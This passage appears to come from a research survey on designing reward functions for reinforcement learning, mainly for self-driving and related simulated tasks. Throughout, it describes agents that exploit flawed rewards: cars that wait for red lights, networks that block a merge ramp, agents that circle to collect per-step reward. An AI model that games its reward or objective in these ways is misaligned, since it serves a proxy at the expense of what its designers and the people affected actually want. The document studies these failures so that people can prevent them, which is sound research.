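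The two real rewards gave similar results. For the junction, p was 0.83, which meant a crash every 0.11 km on a route of about 20 metres. For LeTS-Drive, p was 0.96, or a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with US crash statistics for drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplying the teenagers' risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable even under LeTS-Drive's reward. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the teenager's.

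In that comparison, the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. The score for a crash in the invented example would have to fall from −150 to about −200,000 to require a crash rate that low, and to around −7.5 million to require a sober teenager's.

The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to LeTS-Drive, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police. The LeTS-Drive car averages less than 5 km/h, so some of its collisions might be too slight to report. Still, its reward covers collisions with pedestrians, and the 2,000-fold difference would remain large even if many of the collisions were harmless.

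Knox and colleagues consider a practical argument for lenient crash penalties. A program that has just begun to learn crashes often. If it crashes on half its drives, it averages 50 − 75 = −25 points in the invented example, which is worse than staying parked. It may correctly learn not to drive, and so never get the practice it needs to improve. With a crash score of −50, it would average 25 points and keep driving.

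Knox and colleagues argue that no single crash penalty works throughout training, because the right size depends on how well the program currently drives. While the program crashes on half its drives, any penalty above 100 makes parking the better choice. Once it crashes on only one drive in a thousand, driving still scores better with a penalty of up to 99,900. They therefore suggest setting the true penalty by the risk people would accept, but starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. Ahn and colleagues later did much the same with their smoothness penalty. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They didn't test either proposal on driving and left that to future research.

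One of the better recent designs, by Jaeger and colleagues, is still lenient about crashes. It subtracts only 1 point for a collision, against 100 for completing the route. They say they keep the penalty small so that, early in training, the program isn't penalised for starting to drive. Under this reward, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0, so the design fails the second check. This does no harm on a benchmark that tests how well a car drives once it has set out, but it would matter if a company used the same formula to decide whether the car was ready for the road.

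The true penalty could be set in money. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome at what people would pay for it, which fits Georgiev and colleagues' advice to use real units. US government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life.

### Loopholes, omissions and overlaps

The fourth check is for loopholes, meaning bad behaviour that the formula rewards. If a trained car does something undesirable, the designer can take the recorded drive, change it just enough to remove the fault and calculate the return for each version. If the faulty drive scores higher, there is probably a loophole. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because researchers had found them during tuning and changed the reward.

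Jaeger and colleagues later found a loophole in Roach's reward, which gives points for matching the correct speed. At a red light, the correct speed is zero. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some programs learned to wait through the green light and collect points during the next red one. Most eventually stopped doing this, but even the finished policy slowed down as it approached a green light, apparently to catch the red. The simple reward closes this loophole because a car can earn only 100 points on any route, however long it waits.

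The fifth check is for missing attributes. CARLA's original reward has no term for comfort. Its speed term gives a car points for speeding up and takes the same number away when it slows down again. Over a kilometre, a car that accelerates gently to 60 km/h and one that surges and brakes the whole way but ends at 60 km/h both score 1,003. Jerk therefore has no effect on the score. If surging made the car slightly easier to keep in its lane, a program would learn to surge.

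This omission was still common in 2024, when *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner) listed nine papers with no comfort term. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one policy with a comfort weight of 0.05 and another with a weight of 0, deliberately omitting comfort from the second to compare a simple reward with a complex one.

A reward can include a term for smoothness and still measure it badly. LeTS-Drive's reward subtracts 0.1 at every step in which the car accelerates or brakes. As written, it subtracts 1 point for one second of gentle braking but only 0.1 for a tenth of a second of violent braking, because the penalty does not depend on how sharply the speed changes, which is what a passenger would notice.

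The sixth check is for the opposite mistake, counting the same outcome in two terms. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs penalises a dented bumper twice. The designer can't just delete one of the terms, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair costs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects and damage to the car, and then dropping the last part.

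### Tuning by trial and error

The seventh check covers how the designers arrived at the formula. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error.

A reward designed by trial and error may suit only the conditions in which its designers tuned it. If a team tunes its reward with one learning algorithm and then uses it to compare several, the comparison favours the algorithm used for tuning. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final policy comes from conditions they never tested. They accept trial and error for hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. They also accept it when the designer learns something new about good driving from watching the car and changes the reward only to reflect that. At the time, they knew of no research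 on the consequences of trial-and-error design, though later experiments have observed practitioners doing it.

The eighth check is whether a paper describes the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Only one of the ten closely examined papers did. These details can change what a reward means. The junction reward subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, and a parked car scores −1 because the attempt ends after 20 seconds. When something blocks the car's view of the junction, the same paper allows 60 seconds, so a parked car scores −3. If nothing else changes, the indifference point moves from one crash every 110 metres to one every 47. The formula therefore permits more than twice as many crashes at junctions where the car can see less, even though the crash penalty is the same.

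### More capable programs can do worse

A team that tunes a reward by watching a program drive learns only what that program does with it. A more capable program may find a way to score well that the first one missed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulated tasks and a true goal for each task. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards and scored the results on the true goals. In five of the nine cases, performance on the true goal got worse as the networks grew. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly because the larger networks behaved differently.

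Four of the rewards were for traffic, where the program controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The true goal is to keep everyone's commute short with little acceleration.

| Flaw in the traffic reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true goal? |
|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
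| Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

In one task, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway, and the reward uses average speed as a seemingly reasonable substitute for commute time. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger networks avoided this slowdown by stopping the car on the ramp.

An invented example shows why stopping on the ramp can earn a car a higher reward when the reward is average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges at 20 metres per second and the others slow to 25, the average speed is 24.5. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 27.3. Average journey time gives the opposite ranking if the wait is long. Over a kilometre, the average is about 41 seconds if the ramp car merges. If it stops, the other ten take only 33 seconds each, but after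 it has waited ten minutes the average for all eleven is 85 seconds and still rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the damage in the same simulator. Its true reward is the negative of total commute time, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the self-driving cars behave | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Like human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
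| Trained on average speed, but kept close to human driving | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed made the result about 25 times worse than leaving the cars to drive like people. The third policy did well because its training penalised situations that human drivers rarely get into, such as waiting on a ramp indefinitely. However, the table shows the best of several strengths for that penalty, which the researchers selected using the true reward. A designer without the true reward would need another way to choose the strength.

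A substitute reward can rise and fall with the real goal in ordinary driving and still lead a program trained on it to block a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove like people, but the relationship broke down once a program had trained on speed. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the substitute and the true score in most of their cases, including some in which the true score still fell.

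Four of the nine rewards did no harm as the networks grew, including the traffic reward with too small a penalty for acceleration, so these results don't mean that every flaw gets worse with capability. But network size is only one form of capability. In a video game about flying a plane over a river, Pan and colleagues gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did no worse on the true goal, but longer training first improved the true score and then reduced it. In the traffic task, letting the program set acceleration more finely lowered its true score while its score on the flawed reward stayed about the same.

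Bad policies were also hard to detect automatically. Pan and colleagues gave three detectors a policy known to be acceptable and had them flag others that behaved too differently from it. For the blocked ramp, the best detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other two did so 53 and 55 per cent of the time.

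### What has changed since the review

Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same problems in 2024. Most of the papers they reviewed added the terms together, with or without hand-tuned weights, and many used a fixed collision penalty that was the same for a scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the papers adapted the reward to the driving context. The industry standard for comfort measures vibration in the passenger's spine, which is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. The reviewers found no framework for validating a reward apart from the eight checks, and they considered some of those impractical to carry out by hand, since it is hard to search for every loophole in a task as complicated as driving.

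Some habits persist in newer work. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the lane centre and has no comfort term. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes some account of context by using different rewards for passengers who ask for a fast ride and those who ask for a comfortable one. But its designers set values in the fast-driving reward by what they call empirical fine-tuning, so they decide how much comfort a passenger gives up for speed.

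Some driving rewards multiply terms instead of adding them, as RE+AL does for drones. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) awards points for progress and reduces them with multiplying factors for safety, speed and comfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so a rough ride can remove at most half the points for progress. A collision replaces the score for a 3.2-second stretch of driving with −5. A parked car earns no progress points, so it should score about zero, and the formula passes the crash-or-park check. If full progress earns 1 point per step, a perfect stretch is worth about 27.5 points. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when the chance of a collision is 85 per cent, which is a lenient indifference point. That figure ignores any points the car could earn later, which would make a collision worse for its total score.

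Other researchers have tried to avoid writing a reward formula. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) wanted large pretrained models to judge the driving from a description of the goal. They found "drive safely" too ambiguous, because safe driving can look countless different ways. So they described the opposite, "a collision is happening", and rewarded the car for being in situations that the model rated as unlike that description. This avoids having to define safe driving, but the reward has no separate term for progress or comfort.

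Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written formula and correct it with preference labels. Their program trains on the flawed reward, compares the resulting drives with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction from labels marking which drive is better. When the formula gives the higher score to the drive labeled worse, the correction mainly lowers that score instead of raising the other. In the ramp task, that should mean a lower score for blocking the ramp. The method needed fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch in most of their tasks, but in traffic the two approaches did about equally well early on. The synthetic labels came from the true reward, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with labels from people who disagree about good driving.

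*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) more radically proposes ranking the objectives by priority instead of combining them into one number. It points out that asking a language model to write the reward does not help if the result is still a single sum. Ranking would prevent a car from offsetting a collision with faster progress. But if safety came strictly first, the car would never move, since any movement adds some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an earlier ranked method that gives each objective a threshold, which someone has to tune by hand. For safety, that means deciding how much risk of a crash is acceptable.

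## What happens when practitioners design rewards under observation

The driving teams told Knox and colleagues afterwards that they had tuned their rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 practitioners design rewards for a small task with an exact measure of success, so they could check every finished reward against the stated goal. They also surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

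### A small world with a known goal

The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small square grid and lasts 200 steps. Food lies in one corner, water in another, and walls block some of the routes between them. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but at every later step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten.

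The true measure of success is the number of steps at which the agent is not hungry. To do well, it has to eat until it becomes thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back. The designer controls only four numbers, written [a, b, c, d], which set the reward for each condition the agent can be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the true measure, since it gives one point for every step without hunger. But it gives nothing for drinking, so a program may take a long time to discover that drinking makes eating possible. This tempts designers to add a hint, such as making b higher than a.

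### Rewards that suit one way of training

A reward is overfitted when it works well with its designer's training set-up (the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment) but another reward would work better across the set-ups people might use. Suppose reward X scores 90 with one algorithm and 20 with each of four others, while reward Y scores 80 with all five. A designer who tries only the first algorithm will choose X, although X averages 34 across the five algorithms and Y averages 80.

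To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded rewards that obviously favoured sitting by the water, leaving 5,196. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future rewards. They then changed one setting and trained the agents again. Each score is the total number of steps without hunger during 2,000 training attempts, averaged over ten runs, so a reward scores well only if the agent learns from it quickly.

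One of the settings was the discount factor. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, while at 0.5 it keeps about 0.1 per cent. Agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 6 steps without hunger per attempt at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 47 at 0.8. Each average comes from 1,000 further runs, so luck can't explain the gap.

Booth and colleagues also ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They compared algorithms using 107 rewards written by study participants. PPO, A2C and DDQN are widely used algorithms that rely on neural networks. The learning rate sets how far a program adjusts its estimates after each experience.

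| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
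| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a pair of rewards ranks in the same order under two settings about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because each score rests on only ten runs, and if many rewards work about equally well, their order is partly luck. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], for example, DDQN averaged about 46 steps without hunger per attempt and A2C almost none. When Booth and colleagues ran this comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference was still significant, but it had shrunk by almost half. They repeated such tests only for the most extreme rewards and the best ones. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, as with the robot that preferred to stay at position 0, so part of its effect comes from posing a different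 problem.

Even so, a designer can't assume a reward tuned on one algorithm will suit another. The plain measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best reward for both PPO and A2C, but the best reward for Q-learning at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the plain measure multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05 at every step, so it also contains no hint about drinking. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that defines the problem and another that helps a particular algorithm learn, then judging the result by the first.

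### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were students, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates, though Booth and colleagues call the group experts. Everyone had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each person chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The first 12 struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4×4 grid.

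Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All but one of them added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure.

The instructions asked for a reward that would work wherever the food and water were. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for the true measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. More training would not have helped with the other 16 (53 per cent), because even an agent that learned perfectly from one of those rewards would have been fed less often than it could have been.

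The paper also reports that 68 per cent of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their rewards, leaving out anyone who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues tested every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a person as overfitting if, with at least one of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat the final one by a set margin, which works out at four steps without hunger per attempt. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN about 28 such steps per attempt, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave it about 0.2.

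The test is strict because Booth and colleagues replaced the settings that participants had chosen to go with their rewards, and a reward with values as large as 100 may need a lower learning rate than the standard one. A participant who had tried five rewards could also fail the test in any of twelve comparisons. The 68 per cent result therefore shows that these rewards depended on the rest of the set-up, which matters if other people reuse them, but not that 15 people chose badly for their own agents. The 53 per cent result is stronger evidence of a mistake, because that test kept each participant's own discount factor and did not depend on how well any algorithm learned.

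### Scoring moments instead of adding them up

The participants' remarks suggest why so many rewards failed. About 83 per cent of them set the four numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself. One participant decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

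Each of these numbers looks reasonable alone, but the algorithm adds up the rewards for all the steps. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent has just drunk. It can stay and keep drinking, which leaves it hungry but not thirsty, or it can make a trip to the food. On a lucky trip it reaches the food before thirst returns, eats ten times, and then walks back hungry and thirsty. If we ignore the single step at which thirst sets in, the totals over 28 steps are:

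| What the agent does | Sum of rewards | Total | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 28 × 0.3 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Makes the trip | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 | 3.7 | 10 |

Staying put earns more than twice as much as this trip. Most trips would earn even less, because thirst returns after ten steps on average and the walk alone takes nine. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for this reward is to drink forever.

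The problem was the size of the participant's rewards, not how they ranked the four conditions. The reward [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1] ranks them in the same order, but with it the trip earns 9.82 and staying put earns 0. The total depends on the size of each number and how long the agent spends in each condition. An agent can keep collecting a small reward by staying in a mildly good condition, and this can add up to more than a large reward that is hard to reach.

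About 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty would make it collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The same person submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which causes this behaviour when the food and water are in opposite corners. Knowing about this problem was evidently not enough to avoid it, perhaps because avoiding it takes a calculation like the one in the table for every layout.

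Rewards for vehicles can contain the same mistake. LeTS-Drive's braking penalty, for example, grows with how long the vehicle brakes but ignores how hard. A pilot who helped write a reward by grading single moments of a chase could make the same mistake, even if they judged each moment well.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

One remedy is to have people judge whole trajectories, then check whether the reward totals agree with their judgments. Few designers seem to do this. Of the 24 practitioners in the survey, 18 had judged their reward by watching a trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories.

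Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and the reward ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The coefficient then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. If there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs. It is a version of Kendall's tau, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

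Their example resembles the crash-or-park check for driving rewards. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, with a 90 per cent chance of the safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of the crash, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

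A designer can calculate the coefficient without training a policy or having a formula for the true goal. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Adding the potential-based hints of Ng and colleagues does not change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the Hungry-Thirsty task. Participants saw two finished rewards at a time and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With only the rewards, the ranking and video clips, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when a chart of the two rankings was added. Participants also found the choice less taxing. They took about half as long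 on average with the coefficient alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

The researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the number of steps without hunger, not from a human expert's judgement, and used the same measure to decide which reward trained better agents. The coefficient therefore gave participants a strong clue to the answer, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The study does show that many practitioners can't work out from four numbers what a reward will favour. Without the coefficient, 55 per cent of participants did no better than guessing.

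Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder test with 11 practitioners and a human judge. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must touch down between two flags. Participants set all eight weights of its reward themselves. The judge, one of the researchers, had watched 148 pairs of landings and chosen the better one in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, and after every change they saw the return their weights gave each landing. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

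Rewards from the group that saw the coefficient led to a successful landing 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The difference was only just statistically significant. The other group had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had found good weights, the result would have looked quite different. The coefficient also saved little work, since people who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

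### Using the coefficient to learn the weights

Because the tuning was so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues had a program look for the weights that make the coefficient as high as possible. The coefficient itself is a poor guide for such a search. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the coefficient stays the same and the program can't tell whether it is moving in the right direction. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, which is the average over all labelled pairs of

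y × tanh(α × (G(first) − G(second)))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and G is the return. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. As α grows, the average approaches the original coefficient.

Soft-TAC and the usual method, which fits the Bradley-Terry model, respond differently when the reward model's returns strongly contradict a label. Suppose the reward model gives the rejected trajectory a return 5 higher than the preferred one, and α and β both equal 1. The usual method's gradient for this pair is more than 99 per cent of its maximum. Soft-TAC's is about 0.02 per cent of its maximum, so the pair has almost no effect on training. This protects the reward model from careless labels, but it could equally prevent it from learning from a correct label that its current weights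 contradict.

On the 148 Lunar Lander labels, Soft-TAC produced rewards that led to a successful landing 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the usual method. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reward that comes with the game led to a successful landing 100 per cent of the time.

The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of solo drives by lap time and had the program learn one weight, the reward for progress along the track. The usual method produced a weight of 0.5 and an average lap of 277.7 seconds. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7 and an average lap of 270.7 seconds. The average with the standard reward was 276.0 seconds.

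They also used 118 labels to teach the program to race aggressively or timidly, this time learning only the weights for overtaking and collisions. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC learned a high reward for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. For the timid style, it learned no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty nearly five times the standard one. The aggressive cars hit others and left the track far more often than the timid ones, but finished in better positions.

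These experiments show that a program can recover a driving style from comparisons. But the researchers defined the styles beforehand. They labelled drives as fast based on lap times, and as aggressive based on collisions, attempts to overtake and departures from the track. A passenger asked which of two drives felt more comfortable would have no such criteria to use.

### From objectives to weights in three steps

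The coefficient checks a reward that someone has already proposed. Shi and Knox (2026) describe a procedure for non-specialists to design one in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. People avoid tolls and choose fuel-efficient routes to save money, so both become "minimise cost". "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become "minimise collisions" and "minimise passenger discomfort". Asking why should also remove hints such as staying in the lane. The designer then chooses a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds for time. For passenger discomfort, Shi and Knox suggest passenger satisfaction as a single number, but they do not say how to obtain it, and measuring satisfaction reliably is most of the problem of defining a comfortable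 ride.

Next, the designer chooses which measurements to use as reward terms, because measuring everything would be expensive and some measurements overlap. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others. A quantity is covered if the designer measures it directly or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose harsh braking is the only cause of both passenger discomfort and brake wear. If a discomfort survey costs 10, checking the brakes costs 3 and recording the braking costs 1, the designer can record the braking for 1 instead of paying 13 for the other two. For a large diagram, a standard algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything.

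A reward that penalises harsh braking in place of discomfort penalises a means instead of a result, which Knox and colleagues warned against in their driving review. If rough steering also makes passengers uncomfortable but the diagram leaves it out, the reward will ignore it.

In the final step, a person compares pairs of trajectories to narrow down the weights. For the two aircraft controllers, whose cost was error + w × roughness, suppose w lies between 0 and 2. A question about two flights that tie at w = 1 halves this range, whichever flight the pilot prefers. Seven such questions reduce it to a width of about 0.016. With several weights, each answer rules out part of the region of possible combinations, and the program chooses questions that split the region near its centre. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of weights.

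The program generates the trajectories for these questions, so it can always ask about the trade-off it needs. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another, since the program never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled. But this also prevents it from detecting mistakes. Suppose a pilot's true weight w is 0.7, but the pilot answers the first question incorrectly and the program restricts w to between 1 and 2. Even if the pilot answers every later question correctly, the estimate ends up just above 1, with no sign of the error. Test pilots and examiners judge inconsistently enough to make this a real risk. The Bradley-Terry model handles such mistakes better because it allows for some wrong answers.

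### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code. The best-known system, Nvidia's Eureka, has a language model write a batch of rewards, trains a policy on each and measures how well the policies do. The model then uses the results to write better rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) report in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka outperformed human experts on most of its test tasks.

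*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper about teams of robots, argues that designers will be able to describe the behaviour they want in words instead of writing a formula. Its example is an instruction that robots should work together efficiently without collisions, which it presents as more expressive than any formula. But the instruction does not specify how much delay is worth accepting to make a collision less likely, so the language model has to set a number for this trade-off when it writes the code.

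Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well a description in words conveys such trade-offs. They used the pandemic, blood-sugar and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards for each. They gave a language model a description of the true reward, probably more detailed than a real person could write, and asked it to write the reward as code. They then used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely the model's reward matched the true one. In traffic, the coefficient was 1.00, a perfect match, when the true reward was just average speed, but 0.17 when it balanced speed against safe distances.

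Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method takes only the reward terms from the language model, then fits the weights to preferences between imagined outcomes. For one of the blood-sugar rewards, this raised the coefficient from 0.21 to 0.84, even though another language model supplied the preferences from the same description. The coefficient reached only 0.20 for the traffic reward that balanced speed and distance, so the method does not work for every reward. No people labelled any pairs of outcomes, and the researchers leave open whether people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. Shi and Knox's questions raise the same doubt.

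Language models also make the adding-up mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward written by a model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting these rewards and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper calls this reward flooding, and it is the same fault as rewarding a hungry agent for staying at the water.

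Rewards that the model wrote in one go led to success in 58 per cent of attempts on this task, but results varied widely between runs. When the model received training results and warnings about common faults, and could revise its reward up to three times, success rose to 98 per cent. A reward written by people reached 100 per cent. In a stricter comparison, the model also received the warnings when writing in one go, and the advantage of revising was no longer statistically reliable. Much of the gain may therefore come from warning the model about the faults in advance, which would be easy to try with human designers too.

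The automatic check for reward flooding flags a high reward combined with a low success rate, so it needs a definition of success. It works when the task is unlocking a door. In simulated running, which has no single moment of success, the original version of the check raised false alarms and made the revisions worse. Vehicle handling is more like running, because it has no single moment of success either.

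Language models may also adjust reward weights more steadily than people do. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model and a human expert tuned the same reward under the same conditions. The expert made larger changes in each round, which made performance swing more sharply.

This could save designers a lot of time, but somebody still has to measure how well each policy did. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka cannot define good performance by itself, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) add in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that such a measure may be no easier to design than the reward. A system like Eureka can replace hours of tuning on a task like Hungry-Thirsty, where the measure is obvious, but writing the measure is the hard part when the goal is a comfortable ride or a well-flown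 chase.

Some systems try to do without a human-written measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls have the language model derive its own measures from a description of the task. Their system matched or beat Eureka on their test tasks, but a typical reward it produced failed, so they had to run it several times and keep the best. Ma and colleagues use a model that can interpret video to compare the trained racing cars in pairs and pick a winner. One of the researchers then comments on the winner's driving, and the language model revises the reward. Starting from a deliberately vague description, this method produced cars that could compete with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing program with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. Other systems keep people as judges. *R^2E* (2026) notes that one called Revolve, which rates trajectories the way chess federations rate players, still depends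 on costly human feedback.

A language model can define "good" for training, but other people may not accept its definition. In racing, finishing positions offer an independent check, which Ma and colleagues used. If a language model defined a smooth flight as one with low average jerk, there would be no such check, and a pilot who cares about the largest jolt would have as much reason to object as if an engineer had written the formula.

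### What a known goal leaves out

Agreeing on a goal and writing a reward for it are problems that usually occur together, but Hungry-Thirsty isolates the second. The agent's goal was indisputable and the reward had only four numbers, yet 16 of the 30 people in the study wrote a reward that encoded a different goal. So even if pilots agreed on what good handling means, a designer could still choose reward values whose sum doesn't reflect that agreement.

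The study does not show how often this happens in real projects. An aerospace team has more than an hour and more experience than most of these students, but its reward may have fifteen terms instead of four. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that their method would be hard to apply where nobody can state the true measure. They could call a reward invalid or overfitted only because they could compare it with the number of steps without hunger. If one engineer gives roll a weight of 5 in the jet chase and another gives it 7, there is no similar count to show who is mistaken.

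Trial and error may also be more useful when the goal is unclear. The gridworld study couldn't measure this benefit because its goal was fixed before anyone started, so a participant who watched an agent and changed the reward could only repair it or make it worse. The engineers at Turkish Aerospace, by contrast, realised that they wanted to limit negative g-forces only after watching their simulated jet. Ma and colleagues argue that people who describe a task in words often have an imperfect idea of what they want, and refine it by watching what the agent does.

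The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is easier to apply to handling because it needs only someone's ranking of a set of flights. But in its two studies with practitioners, the rankings came from a formula in one and from a single researcher in the other. If two pilots rank the same flights differently, a reward could score 0.9 against one ranking and 0.3 against the other, and the coefficient gives no basis for choosing between the rankings. Muslimani and colleagues leave the use of several experts to future work.

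## Learning a readable reward for jet handling from preferences

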